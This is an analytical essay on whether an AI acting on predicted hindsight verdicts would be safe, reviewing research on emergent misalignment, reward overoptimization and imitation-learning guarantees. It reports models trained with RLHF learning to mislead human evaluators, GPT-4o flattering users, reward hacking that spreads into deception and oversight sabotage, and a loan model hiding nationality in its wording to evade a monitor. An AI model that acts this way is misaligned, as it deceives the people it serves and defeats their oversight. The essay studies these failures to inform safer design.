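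The ratio could be high, because people plan, and much of what they write describes or carries out their plans. To predict what an engineer will do about a failing pump, a model has to work out what she wants and how she could achieve it. Hubinger (2020) notes in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* that an AI could acquire agency by imitating a person who already has it, without any reinforcement learning. Its plans might then match human plans in familiar situations but differ in unusual ones that the training data don't cover.

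However, working out somebody's plan is different from wanting it to succeed. A novelist can work out how a murderer would hide a body without wishing anyone dead. In a related distinction, Hubinger separates a *myopic* model, which chooses its output by a fixed standard such as closeness to what a person would say, from a model that chooses its output for its consequences. The forum post is right that supervised training does not directly push a model towards choosing outputs for their consequences.

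Even a model without goals can give the agent harmful plans, because the agent in the proposal follows whatever answer the model gives. If the model answers as a schemer would, the agent carries out the scheme. How often the model produces harmful plans depends on whose answers it has learned to predict.

### Narrow training with broad effects

Experiments on *emergent misalignment* show that fine-tuning can change a model's answers on subjects its training examples never covered. Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned language models, including GPT-4o, on insecure code written in answer to programming questions. The models then gave hostile or harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) notes that secure code did not have this effect, and neither did insecure code presented as educational material. The effect therefore depended less on the flawed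 code itself than on what it implied about an assistant that would pass it off as good.

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, found the same effect after training models on bad advice about subjects such as health, law and car maintenance. After training on incorrect car advice, GPT-4o answered a request for quick ways to make money by suggesting a bank robbery. They also looked for patterns inside the model that became stronger during this training. The most influential one, which they call a "toxic persona", is usually active when the model processes quotations from morally questionable characters. Their explanation is that a model learns many characters from the text it is first trained on, and that training on bad answers strengthens the characters who would give them, including their other behaviour.

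Later work found the effect in other models:

- Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, trained four openly available models on subtly harmful medical, legal and security answers. Between 16.67% and 35% of their replies to general questions were misaligned, compared with at most 0.42% after training on good answers.
- *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) reports rates of 26.8%, 34.5% and 27.3% for models trained on medical, financial and sports data, using 168 questions from outside those subjects.

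All of these models learned by supervised training, the method the forum post relies on. The post says mistakes in the training data will most likely make the model less accurate rather than less safe. That may be true when the errors are scattered, but it is wrong when they are all of one kind.

The exact percentages depend on how the replies are scored. When Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, scored the same replies with different AI judges and cut-offs, the misalignment rate ranged from 3.7% to 12.9%. They also fine-tuned a model on harmless but unusual data, which gave a rate of 5.88% for unpopular aesthetic preferences and 4.52% for another subject. A rate of 5% may therefore reflect only the effect of training on unusual data. Rates near 30% are harder to explain this way, though the studies used different models and judges.

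Gupta and colleagues also warn against inferring a goal from behaviour alone, since role-play or confusion can produce the same words. These experiments show that a model can learn to predict the answers of a worse character than its developers intended, but none shows that supervised training gave a model a lasting aim.

The damage may be easy to repair. Wang and colleagues took a model that had learned from 6,000 examples of insecure code and trained it on 120 examples of secure code, which almost eliminated the misaligned answers. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) saw what looked like a similarly quick recovery, but the good answers in their data were much longer than the bad ones, and most of the quick recovery disappeared once they made the lengths similar. A developer who sees the bad answers vanish after a little retraining should check that the model hasn't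 just learned to write longer replies.

### Where the verdicts would come from

The obvious way to make a model predict hindsight verdicts is to train it on many of them. The forum post says such a collection would be hard to create, so it proposes using general questions and answers instead. Liang and colleagues trained their shopping chatbot on about 10,000 simulated comparisons. A company that carefully reviewed 200 decisions a year would need 50 years to collect as many real verdicts, and by then most of them would be about circumstances that had changed.

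Adding later verdicts to the training data, as the post proposes, could gradually fill this gap, but some of those verdicts would come from earlier versions of the AI. The post describes the risk that small errors will add up across versions. For example, a perfectly aligned model might produce one that is 95% aligned, which then produces one that is 92% aligned. Nobody has a unit for measuring alignment this way, but if each version kept 95% of the previous version's alignment, the tenth successor would have about 60% of the original's alignment and the twentieth about 36%.

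The jury of earlier versions should help here, because its oldest members predate most of the drift. But how much it helps depends on how many jurors the developers require to agree. Suppose, as before, that five jurors each independently approve 20% of bad examples, and that each also rejects 10% of good ones.

| Approval rule | Good examples accepted | Bad examples accepted |
|---|---|---|
| All five jurors | 59% | 1 in 3,125 |
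| At least four of the five | 92% | About 1 in 150 |

The good examples that the jury rejects will often be ones that earlier versions of the AI fail to understand, such as praise for a move that looked like a blunder. These are also the examples where the AI could learn the most from hindsight. So a jury that prevents drift by holding every new version to old opinions will also prevent some improvements.

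Research on emergent misalignment gives some support to the jury. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, broad misalignment appeared when 25% of the health examples or 75% of the code examples were bad. If 10% of the proposed examples were bad, and a filter removed four-fifths of those while keeping all the good ones, only about 2% of the accepted examples would be bad. But Wang and colleagues caution that their figures are not a safe lower limit. The toxic persona was already noticeably more active when 5% of the data was bad, although the model still passed every test for misalignment.

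A jury can also miss the harmful examples. In Vetter and colleagues' experiments, the training answers had already been filtered to remove openly harmful ones and any that safety classifiers flagged as dangerous, yet the remaining answers were enough to produce the high rates they found. They also cite work by Cloud and colleagues, which found that a model can pass on its traits through data that seem unrelated to those traits and that no juror would have a reason to reject.

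It may also matter whether people or models write the verdicts. Vetter and colleagues trained models on web pages that strongly activated the harmful personas, many of them about villains and domination. Training on this human-written text did not reliably cause coherent misalignment. They also trained models on questions and answers that a language model had written from the same pages. One model then gave misaligned replies up to 10.42% of the time, with few incoherent ones. The cause could be the question-and-answer format or something about text written by models. The forum post's later verdicts could be in that format and written by models, so it would be safer to have people write as many of them as possible.

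### A predictor that explains instead of advising

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Yoshua Bengio and colleagues, 2025) proposes an AI without goals, called *Scientist AI*. One part produces theories that could explain its observations, and another uses those theories to answer questions. Both parts keep track of uncertainty. Bengio has since founded a nonprofit, LawZero, to develop the idea.

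The forum post describes its proposal as similar to Scientist AI, because both avoid reinforcement learning and both are meant to produce a model with no aims in the world. But Scientist AI is meant to explain the world, not to imitate or please people. If a coolant causes cancers that nobody will trace to it, a perfect predictor of hindsight verdicts would predict that the manager will be satisfied. A Scientist AI that worked as intended would show that the coolant probably causes cancer. People would still have to decide how much risk is acceptable and trust answers they can't check.

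One proposed use of the Scientist AI is as a guardrail for other AI systems. Before an agent acts, the Scientist AI estimates the probability that the action will cause serious harm, and the agent may act only if the estimate is low enough. This works better if the agent doesn't look for ways around it. Suppose the guardrail wrongly approves one harmful action in 10,000. An agent that tries 10,000 independent variations of a harmful action then has a 63% chance of getting at least one approved.

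### Why the highest-rated action is overrated

The same thing happens when an AI searches for the action with the highest predicted rating. Suppose the pump manufacturer's AI predicts how the purchasing manager would rate every possible supply contract. The predictions may be right on average, but some are too high and others too low. The AI picks the contract with the highest prediction, which probably ranks first partly because its rating was overestimated. James Smith and Robert Winkler named this the *optimizer's curse* in 2006.

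Its size is easy to calculate if the errors are independent and follow a normal distribution. Sizes are given in units of the typical error (one standard deviation). In the second column below, all the contracts are equally good, so the winner's lead is entirely error. In the third, the contracts' true values vary as much as the errors do. The fourth gives the chance that the AI comes across an exploit if one contract in 10,000 is an exploit.

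| Contracts considered | How much the winner is overrated if all are equal | True value of the winner if contracts vary | Chance of meeting an exploit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.5 | 1.1 | 0.1% |
| 1,000 | 3.2 | 2.3 | 9.5% |
| 1,000,000 | 4.9 | 3.4 | Almost 100% |

The third column shows that a search can be worthwhile even though it overrates what it finds. Half of the winner's predicted rating is real, and that half keeps growing as the AI considers more contracts, though the AI should expect the winner to fall short of its predicted rating.

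This changes if some contracts are exploits. Suppose an exploit has a true value of −10 but a predicted rating of +10, perhaps because its wording confuses the rating model. The AI then picks an exploit over any ordinary contract whenever it finds one. The average true value of its choice is about 1.1 with either ten or 1,000 contracts, because the exploits cancel the benefit of the wider search. With a million contracts, it is −10. The three cases have the same judge and rating model and differ only in the amount of searching.

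Hindsight doesn't remove this problem. It can make the judge's ratings more accurate, but the AI has to choose before she gives them, so it relies on predictions. Those predictions will be least reliable for actions unlike any that people have rated, and a wide search will consider many of these.

One partial remedy is to trust surprising predictions less. Suppose true values have a standard deviation of 1. A familiar contract has a predicted rating of 2 with a typical error of 0.5, and a strange one has a predicted rating of 4 with a typical error of 2. The best estimate of each true value is the prediction divided by one plus the square of its typical error, which is 1.6 for the familiar contract and 0.8 for the strange one. The AI should therefore choose the familiar contract, provided it has accurate estimates of these errors.

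Another remedy is to search less hard. In 2015, Jessica Taylor proposed *quantilization*, in which the AI picks at random from, say, the top 1% of a set of ordinary actions instead of taking the best one. In the example, exploits make up at most one in 100 of that top group, so the average true value is about 1.8, which is higher than with a full search of 1,000 or a million contracts. But even one exploit in 100 choices is too many if the exploit could be disastrous enough.

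### How true value falls under heavy search

Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured this effect for language models in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). They used one large rating model in place of a human judge and trained smaller models to imitate its ratings. They then used an imitator's ratings either to select among a language model's answers or to train the language model, and had the large model rate the resulting answers. At first both ratings rose. With further optimisation, the imitator's ratings kept rising while the large model's levelled off and then fell.

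They fitted simple formulas to the results. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence, a standard measure of how far the optimised system's outputs have moved from those of the original. Then the gain in the large model's score, R, is roughly:

R = d(α − βd) when the system picks the best of n answers

R = d(α − β log d) when reinforcement learning trains the system

The constants α and β depend on the models and the data. Picking the best of n answers gives a KL divergence of log n − (n − 1)/n. With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.25, the gain is 0.83 for ten answers, peaks at 1.00 for about 150, and falls to 0.38 for a million. Developers who see only the imitator's score can't tell where the peak is, because that score keeps rising after the gain starts to fall.

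Rafailov and colleagues found in 2024 that methods which train directly on human preferences, without a separate rating model, often deteriorate in a similar way. In *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024), Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso proved that careful optimisation still improves true value if very large rating errors are rare enough. If such errors are more common, a system can get an extremely high rating while staying close to its original behaviour and doing no better than before. Very large errors seemed to be rare enough in the rating models they tested. But those models rated language models' replies, so the tests are weak evidence about ratings of actions that nobody has tried.

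A pure predictor avoids part of this problem because it returns an action that people are likely to name, and people rarely name a contract with odd wording that happens to confuse a rating model. But for the same reason, it tends to miss good actions that nobody would have thought of.

### Training on ratings

Developers of leading AI systems in 2026 first train them to predict text and then use reinforcement learning, so arguments about models that only predict do not apply to these systems. The forum post acknowledges advantages of reinforcement learning, including learning from reality and concentrating on the skills a task requires. To match these without rewards, it relies on two techniques, one that focuses a model's learning on the current question and one that adds new experience to the model as it works. According to the post, neither technique has a public solution yet.

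Reinforcement learning from ratings is also a kind of search, spread over all of training. The system tries many ways of behaving and keeps those that score well. If some score well because they fool the judge, the system can learn to fool her.

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether this happens with real people. In one task, a model wrote programs to solve difficult problems. A program counted as correct if it passed every test in a thorough set, which averaged 34 tests. The reward in training required it to pass only the two simplest tests, because a pilot study had found that people usually check programs with a few simple tests. Ten students with programming experience then had ten minutes per program to decide whether it was correct. They could run it and write their own tests.

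In the other task, the model answered questions about long passages. It chose one of two answers and argued for it, and people had three minutes to decide which answer was right. The researchers trained one model on a general measure of what chatbot users prefer and another on judgements of similar arguments.

| Task and reward | Evaluators' error rate before RLHF | After | Wrong outputs they accepted before RLHF | After |
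|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programs | 31.3% | 45.7% | 29.6% | 47.9% |
| Questions, general reward | 40.8% | 48.2% | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Questions, task-specific reward | 42.9% | 58.5% | 41.0% | 65.1% |

People approved of the programs 14.3 percentage points more often after RLHF, but the programs were hardly any more likely to be correct. With the task-specific reward, people evaluating the answers did worse than chance. The people evaluating programs weren't being lazy, since they spent slightly longer on the ones written after RLHF and wrote slightly more tests for them.

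The programs had become harder to read, with fewer separate parts and more complicated logic, so people relied more on simple tests. The model had learned to write programs that passed those tests. In one example, a program that passed 26.8% of the thorough tests passed every test the evaluator wrote, while an earlier program for the same problem passed 58.3% of the thorough tests but failed the evaluator's first test. In the reading task, the model became better at inventing evidence and at arguing consistently for a wrong answer.

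The study is stronger evidence than experiments that deliberately induce models to mislead people, because nobody had asked these models to do so. But the models were small, with seven billion parameters, and the evaluators had little time. The increase in the evaluators' errors on programs was only just statistically significant.

Another result from the same study supports using hindsight. When Wen and colleagues used actual correctness as the reward, the models became more accurate, and their wrong outputs misled people far less often. A judge who sees how a program performs on all 34 tests is in a similar position to one who learns how a decision turned out. But the verdict of a customer who uses the program for a week and happens to need only its simplest features is like the flawed reward.

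Later research found that learning to cheat can affect a model's behaviour elsewhere. Wang and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train OpenAI's o3-mini with a grader that preferred incorrect answers, and the model became broadly misaligned. In a separate test, models that had learned to cheat on real programming problems did not become broadly misaligned, but they did become more deceptive and more likely to sabotage oversight. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) independently reproduced a link between cheating in reinforcement learning and wider misalignment, and confirmed that *inoculation prompting* reduces the effect. In this method, developers tell the model during training that the cheating is allowed, so that it doesn't learn to see itself as dishonest. Training on invented documents meant to implant a similar belief did not work, even though the model appeared to have accepted the belief.

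A judge who can be fooled may therefore do more damage than her mistaken ratings suggest, because when she rewards a trick, the model may also learn that it is the kind of system that plays tricks.

### The flattering update to GPT-4o

OpenAI had a similar problem with ChatGPT, which hundreds of millions of people used. On April 25, 2025, it released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time. Users soon complained that the new version flattered them and agreed with almost anything, including bad ideas. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days after its release.

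In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI said the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believed that this and other changes together weakened the main reward, which had limited flattery. The standard tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt something was slightly off, but OpenAI released the update anyway. In an earlier post, OpenAI said it had paid too much attention to short-term feedback.

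This supports the case for later ratings, since a reply can feel good and still be bad advice. But the users who gave a thumbs-up did not correct the mistake by changing their ratings afterwards. Other people recognised the pattern by comparing examples in public. A person who sees only her own conversations may keep believing the chatbot's praise of her business plan, at least until the business fails.

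### Approval before the outcome, or after it

Farquhar and colleagues worry most about strategies that take several steps, where an early step makes a later human evaluation less reliable. Ordinary reinforcement learning encourages these strategies because it gives an early step credit for the rewards that follow.

Suppose the AI picks a valve supplier and later writes the review of that supplier's performance. The manager scores each step from 0 to 1.

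| Supplier | Score for the choice | Score for the later review | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps clear delivery records | 0.7 | 0.6 | 1.3 |
| Keeps records nobody can follow | 0.5 | 0.9 | 1.4 |

The second supplier lets the AI write a flattering review that the manager can't check. Ordinary reinforcement learning favours the higher total score, so the AI learns to choose that supplier. Under the MONA training method, the choice of supplier earns only the score the manager gives it at the time, so the AI learns to pick the supplier with clear records.

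In general, ordinary reinforcement learning favours the action that maximises the immediate reward plus the expected rewards of all later steps. MONA instead maximises:

r_I(s, a) + r_A(s, a)

Here r_I is the reward for taking action a in situation s, and r_A is the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves future prospects. The agent can still carry out long plans, but only if the overseer can see how each step helps. Farquhar and colleagues prove that this training method removes the agent's incentive to influence later situations and rewards. The agent still has an incentive to make its current action look good.

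One test of MONA used a language model that decided loan applications. The model first rewrote each application without the applicant's nationality, then made its decision using only the rewritten version. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The researchers set up the data so that nationality always predicted the correct decision, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to hide nationality in the tone of the rewritten applications. It described the same finances favourably for a Welsh applicant and doubtfully for an English one, and the monitor did not detect this. With MONA, the model did not learn to hide nationality in this way.

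It is less clear that the model hid nationality to escape the penalty. In one run, the researchers accidentally rewarded it for mentioning nationality, and it still used tone instead. They think the model already tended not to mention nationality before this training.

In a second experiment, a model wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program. Ordinary reinforcement learning taught it to write correct but very easy tests, which poor programs could pass. The model trained with MONA earned a lower reward but wrote better programs.

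Farquhar and colleagues also tried an approval score that depended on outcomes. After the model summarised an application, a fixed, older copy of it made the decision, and the result determined the summary's score. The model again learned to hide the applicant's nationality in the summary's tone, this time to influence the copy's decision. Farquhar and colleagues present this as an example of how hindsight feedback, such as that of Liang and colleagues, can fail.

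The two groups are mostly worried about different failures:

| Situation | Approval before the outcome | Rating after the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| One reply raises false hopes | Rewards it | Penalises it, if the judge sees what went wrong |
| An early step corrupts a later evaluation | Gives no credit for the corruption | Rewards it |
| A good move looks like a blunder | Discourages it | Rewards it, if the judge recognises its value |
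| A reckless choice happens to succeed | Penalises it, if the judge understands the risk | Usually rewards it |

For the chatbots people already use, the evidence favours later ratings. The misleading programs and the flattering replies each took only one step, and Farquhar and colleagues say that MONA does not prevent such single-step tricks. They would deal with flattery in other ways, such as giving the judge better help. Their experiments used artificial two-step situations or a simple game on a grid. They did not recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025, because it might reduce performance and the risks it guards against were still limited.

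Their argument becomes stronger as AI systems take on longer tasks. An AI that works alone for a week can influence many of the records that people will later use to judge it. It may also find a strategy that nobody understands, and people won't be able to tell from a good result whether the strategy was brilliant or had corrupted the measurement. Approval given in advance would rule out both kinds of strategy. Whether that is worth it depends on how much people would lose by missing the brilliant strategies and how much damage the corrupting ones could do.

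Developers could combine the two ideas by using outcomes to teach the judge rather than to reward the AI. The manager could study how last year's suppliers performed, learn which claims to distrust, and then rate this year's bids before anyone signs a contract. The AI would not be rewarded directly for how the year turned out, so it would have less reason to tamper with the delivery records. But the manager would learn only from past cases, and if the AI had chosen those suppliers and kept their records, it could still influence what she learned.

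Removing the reward, as the forum post proposes, doesn't settle the disagreement. Although a pure predictor has no incentive to corrupt an evaluation, accurate predictions of which action people will praise a year from now reflect whatever happens in that year, including anything that makes the evaluation less reliable. An agent that searches those predictions for the most praised action could choose the supplier with unreadable records without ever receiving a reward. To get MONA's protection, the model would have to predict what people would approve of before they knew the outcome, and the proposal would no longer rely on hindsight.

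## Whether following predicted verdicts is as safe as deciding without AI

An AI that sometimes takes reckless bets or corrupts an evaluation could still be safer than the people it replaces, because people do these things too. That would be enough to support the second claim in the 2026 forum post, that acting on predicted verdicts is no less safe than people making the same decisions without AI.

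### What "no less safe" means

Let B be a serious harm, such as an explosion at a chemical plant within the next ten years. Let P_AI(B) be its probability if an AI runs the plant by following predicted verdicts, and P_H(B) its probability on the unaided baseline, where the operators decide everything themselves. The claim is that, for every serious harm:

P_AI(B) ≤ P_H(B)

Imagine the same ten years twice, with the same weather, equipment faults and luck, once with the AI and once without it. The AI might prevent an explosion that the operators would have caused, or cause one that they would have avoided. So:

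P_AI(B) = P_H(B) − P(the AI prevents B) + P(the AI adds B)

If the operators alone have a 2% chance of an explosion, and the AI prevents 1.5 percentage points of that risk but adds 0.3 of its own, the risk falls to 0.8%. Following predicted verdicts is at least as safe as deciding without AI whenever the AI prevents at least as much risk as it adds.

This is a strict standard if it applies to each harm separately. Suppose the AI could also open a thousand valves at once and release a cloud of gas, which no operator could do by hand. The baseline probability of this accident is zero, so the AI fails the test even if its chance of causing the accident is one in a billion and it has prevented dozens of fires. Comparing total expected harm would be more reasonable. But then somebody has to decide how many fires are as bad as one gas cloud over a town, and the post's claim doesn't settle that.

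### The case for the claim

The AI predicts the verdicts of the same people who would otherwise decide. If they would condemn an explosion, the AI can judge by their standard without anyone having to write it down.

The predicted judge can also have more time than the real operator. An operator on a night shift may have thirty seconds to respond to an alarm. An AI could predict what she would recommend after spending a week with the plant's records and discussing the problem with two colleagues, and act on that prediction within the thirty seconds. That should prevent some accidents caused by haste or tiredness.

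Finally, the proposal gives the AI no goal that competes with the operators' goals, provided training does not produce one by accident. An AI that maximises fuel savings has a reason to switch off an alarm that keeps slowing production, but an AI that predicts people's verdicts has a reason to do so only if people would approve of switching it off.

Cohen and Hutter (2025), in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, argue that even very advanced systems trained to imitate people would probably not cause human extinction, and they reply to six published arguments that such systems might. Most of those arguments involve a subroutine inside the imitator, so they concern what training produces. But the paper's conclusion is about systems that do what a person would do, while the hindsight proposal is about a system that does what a person would praise.

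### How small copying errors grow

Even a system that only copies people can get into situations that those people never get into. Suppose an AI learns to steer a ship from a captain who always stays in the channel. If a small error takes the ship out of the channel, the AI has no examples to follow there, so it is more likely to make another error.

Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2022), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, review earlier results on this problem. Ross and Bagnell showed in 2010 that if the copy makes mistakes a fraction ε of the time in the situations that the captain gets into, its total error over a voyage of T steps is at most T²ε. This is because the chance of a first mistake is at most about Tε, and each mistake could spoil as many as T steps. They also found a better way to train the copy, which reduces the limit to Tε where it is possible to recover from a mistake.

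With an error rate of one in 10,000, the limits on the expected number of errors are:

| Steps (T) | Ordinary copying (T²ε) | Better training, recoverable mistakes (Tε) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.01 | 0.001 |
| 100 | 1 | 0.01 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 0.1 |

A copy that looks almost perfect in tests could therefore go wrong for a tenth of a long voyage. These are worst cases, and a real ship may drift back into the channel by luck. But the results also assume that training can restart after a failure, which here would mean giving the AI a new ship each time it sank one.

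### An imitator that asks when it is unsure

Cohen, Hutter and Nanda wanted a guarantee for a world that never restarts. Their imitator begins with a list of possible descriptions, or models, of the person it is copying, and gives each one a starting weight. At every step it does the following:

1. It updates the weights according to what the person has done so far, so models that predicted her choices well gain weight.
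2. It keeps the plausible models. A model stays in this group if its weight is at least a fraction α of the combined weight of itself and all the models ranked above it.
3. For each possible action, it finds the lowest probability that any plausible model assigns to the person taking it. It takes the action itself with that probability.
4. These lowest probabilities usually add up to less than 100%. With the remaining probability, it asks the person to choose.

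Suppose the AI is copying a purchasing manager and has three plausible models of her left.

| | Supplier 1 | Supplier 2 | Supplier 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 70% | 20% | 10% |
| Model B | 60% | 30% | 10% |
| Model C | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| The AI's own choice | 50% | 20% | 0% |

The last row adds up to 70%, so the AI asks the manager 30% of the time. It never picks the third supplier on its own, because one plausible model implies that she never would. If Model A is correct, the firm gets the second supplier 26% of the time, 20% from the AI's own choices and 6% from hers. She alone would have chosen it 20% of the time. As long as the true model is among the plausible ones, no action becomes more than 1.3 times as likely as if she decided alone. As the AI learns, the plausible models' predictions become more similar and it asks less often.

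Increases like this can multiply over many steps, so a guarantee about whole histories is harder to get. Let B be any event in the first t steps, and P_d(B) its probability if the person, whom Cohen and colleagues call the demonstrator, chooses every action. Let E be the event that the true model of her is always in the plausible group, and D the event that B and E both happen. Their Theorem 5 limits the probability of D when the imitator is running:

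P_i(D) ≤ t²s / (log[t²s / (27 P_d(B))] − 3 log log[1 + t^(2/3) s^(1/3) / (3 P_d(B)^(1/3))])³

Here s = |A| α⁻³ (24/w + 12), where |A| is the number of possible actions and w is the starting weight of the true model. The theorem depends on several assumptions:

- The true model of the demonstrator is on the list. The list may be infinite, as long as it is possible to number its entries.
- The world and the demonstrator react to an action in the same way whether the imitator or the demonstrator chose it. Cohen and colleagues call this *fairness*.
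- The designers have set α well below w. They prove that E has a probability of at least 1 − α/w, so a badly chosen α makes the guarantee worthless. But w depends on the true model, which nobody knows, and they have no general advice on how to estimate it.

The limit approaches zero as P_d(B) does. If the manager would never do something that leads to B, the imitator won't cause B either while E holds. This result is very close to the forum post's claim and applies to any harm, however bad.

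The guarantee is much weaker for harms that are merely unlikely. With three possible actions, 100 steps, a starting weight of 0.1 and an α of 0.001, the chance of E is at least 99%. The formula then guarantees a probability below 1% for D only if the manager's own probability of causing B is less than one in a number with nearly 400,000 digits. The formula is a worst case and probably far too pessimistic, but the theorem gives useful protection only against what the demonstrator would practically never do.

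Cohen and colleagues also ran a toy example, which went much better. An employee of a travel agency recommends restaurants to three fussy clients. For each request she specifies four features, such as whether the restaurant should have a Michelin star, and a client leaves once it becomes clear that the recommendations don't match their tastes. The imitator started with about half a million possible models of her. On average it consulted her roughly 487 times in 32,768 steps. About three-eighths of the steps included a request, so it consulted her on roughly 4% of requests. No client left in any of the 20 runs.

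This shows that the method can work without constant supervision, but the experiment deliberately included the true model on the list. A real person would not match any model exactly, as Cohen and colleagues acknowledge. Twenty runs also can't rule out a moderate risk. If the chance of losing a client were 10% per run, all 20 runs would still avoid a loss about 12% of the time.

### Why staying close to an ordinary imitation guarantees less

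Developers don't train language models this way. When they apply reinforcement learning to a model that predicts human text, they usually add a KL divergence penalty to keep the result close to the original model. *RL, but Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) explains why this may not keep the system close to the people the original model imitates.

An agent can behave much like a good model of people and still be far from the people themselves, as measured by KL divergence. Suppose the people would never lock their colleagues out of the control room, but the model, which learned from a limited number of examples, gives this a probability of one in 100,000. The model is still excellent, and an agent that behaves exactly like it has a KL divergence from it of zero. But the agent's KL divergence from the people is infinite, because it sometimes does something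 they would never do.

The gap is largest in new situations. Suppose the plant has never lost its phone lines. For every theory of how operators behave, there is a rival theory that makes the same predictions until the phones fail, and then predicts that operators will do whatever earns the most reward. Past data cannot favour either one. If the rival takes only 20 more bits to describe, an ideally open-minded predictor must give it at least about a millionth of the other's weight. An agent can therefore switch to pure reward-seeking once the phones fail, for a one-off penalty of at most 20 bits. After that, the predictor predicts more of the same, so the agent can continue with almost no further penalty.

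More training data makes simple, unprecedented events rarer, but Cohen and colleagues prove that the decline is extremely slow. They mention self-driving cars, which still encounter new road conditions despite enormous datasets.

They also tested part of the argument on a language model, Mixtral. An agent played a teacher, and its reward was how positive a simulated student's replies sounded. Its total KL divergence from the original model was limited to 10 or 20 nats per conversation. A limit of 10 nats still lets the agent always do something that the original model does in only about one in 22,000 conversations. With 20 nats, the agent learned to say nothing at all. The student then said nothing either, which counted as neutral and earned half the maximum reward. With 10 nats, the agent moved some way towards saying nothing. Another language model preferred the original teacher in 85%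 of comparisons with the 10-nat agent and 89% with the 20-nat agent.

Silence isn't a catastrophe, and the proof concerns an idealised predictor that nobody could build. The forum post's proposal also involves no reinforcement learning, and a model that gives only its most probable answer would rarely give a one-in-a-million answer. The danger returns if the AI searches for the action with the highest predicted rating, because that search can pick out the very possibilities the model couldn't rule out.

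Cohen and colleagues suggest replacing the ordinary model with the imitator that gives each action its lowest plausible probability. As long as the true model of the people remains among the plausible ones, an agent within a given distance of this imitator is also within that distance of the people. They say the agent would then avoid anything the person *might* never do, not only what the person is known never to do. But the calculation is far too large to carry out, and nobody has a practical approximation they would trust where a catastrophe is possible.

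### Actions people would approve of but never take

An AI that acted exactly as its operators would might prevent few of the accidents they would cause, but it would add few of its own. An AI that follows predicted verdicts is supposed to do better than the operators, so it has to act differently from them.

Suppose an AI adjusts 3,000 valves on a reactor every second, which lets it run the reactor close to its pressure limit and save a lot of fuel. No operator could do this by hand, so without AI there is no chance of an explosion caused by running the reactor this way. An AI that imitates the operators would never do it either. But operators who look at the fuel bills will probably say it was the best decision of the year, so an AI that chooses by predicting their verdict will do it, and all the risk of such an explosion comes from using that AI.

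Applying the theorem to the judge instead, by treating her verdicts as the actions to imitate, would not prevent the harm. The AI would then be unlikely to produce a verdict that she would be unlikely to give, but she would give the verdict "running near the limit was best", and the harm comes from acting on that verdict.

The fairness assumption fails as well. The AI's predicted verdict decides what happens, while the same verdict from the judge a year later comes too late to affect it. The imitator's safety also depends on getting an answer in time when it is unsure, but the judge can't give a hindsight verdict until the outcome is known. If the AI asks her earlier, she can only say what she thinks now, which is approval without hindsight.

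The AI could use predicted verdicts only to choose among actions that people might plausibly have taken. For example, if an operator might have reduced the pressure on either Tuesday or Friday, the AI could pick the day it predicts she will later think was right. But it would then miss most of the discoveries that make hindsight attractive, such as good moves that look like blunders at first.

*Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) gives a more hopeful view of combining safety with greater ability. It argues that a model that predicts people could produce work that nobody has yet been able to do, for example by predicting what people would write in an imagined future. The model would still be limited to what some conceivable person could produce, so it might be as safe as an imitator. But a conceivable person could write a great many things, including plans that no actual person has ever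 tested.

*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (2020) describes an agent that asks a mentor for help and eventually performs at least about as well as the mentor. The paper argues that the agent will plausibly do much better than some mentors, but the argument is informal apart from one toy case. It also cites a proof that a stronger guarantee, that the agent eventually acts optimally in every environment, would rule out safe behaviour, because an agent has to try things to learn what is optimal, and some of them may be fatal.

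### Limits that help to keep people safe

People are slow, get tired, and need other people's help. These limits make them less useful, but may also be part of why people with bad judgement do so little damage. A plant manager with a reckless plan has to persuade an engineer to draw it up and a crew to carry it out. Any of them can refuse, and the work takes months, which gives others a chance to notice. If an AI can do all the work itself, the same judgement may no longer be safe.

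Even if each of the AI's decisions is as safe as the operator's, the plant can be less safe because the AI makes decisions faster. Suppose that each decision, whether hers or the AI's, has a one-in-a-million chance of causing a disaster. The operator makes ten decisions a day, so her risk over a year is about 0.4%. The AI makes 1,000 a day, so its risk is about 31%.

A similar worry applies to copying people in general. Some ordinary people would probably abuse power over everyone else. Nobody has data on how an ordinary person would behave with that much power, so a model trained on ordinary people has to extrapolate.

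One reply is that developers can choose whom to copy. Some people do make the world better, and the AI doesn't have to be like the average person. Another reply is that no AI is likely to gain such power overnight. If many similar systems spread gradually through the economy, they could limit one another. Very few people would want to destroy humanity, either.

These replies make extinction less likely, but they don't show that following predicted verdicts is as safe as deciding without AI. The people chosen for their good judgement have shown it only while working within ordinary limits. Developers could give the AI similar limits, such as a cap on how many valves it may change in an hour or a rule that a second person must agree. But each limit costs money, and a competitor could copy the system without them.

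### Disasters that leave no verdict

If an action kills everyone who would have judged it, nobody will ever condemn it. Suppose a risky plan has a 10% chance of killing them all, and would get favourable verdicts 95% of the time if they survive. A safe plan would get favourable verdicts 90% of the time. If the AI considers only the verdicts that people will give, it compares 95% with 90% and chooses the risky plan. If it counts a missing verdict as unfavourable, the risky plan's rate falls to 85.5% and the AI chooses the safe plan.

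The same thing happens on a smaller scale when a firm goes bankrupt and stops reviewing its decisions. If developers collect verdicts only from firms that survived, they will overrate the kinds of decisions that bankrupted the others.

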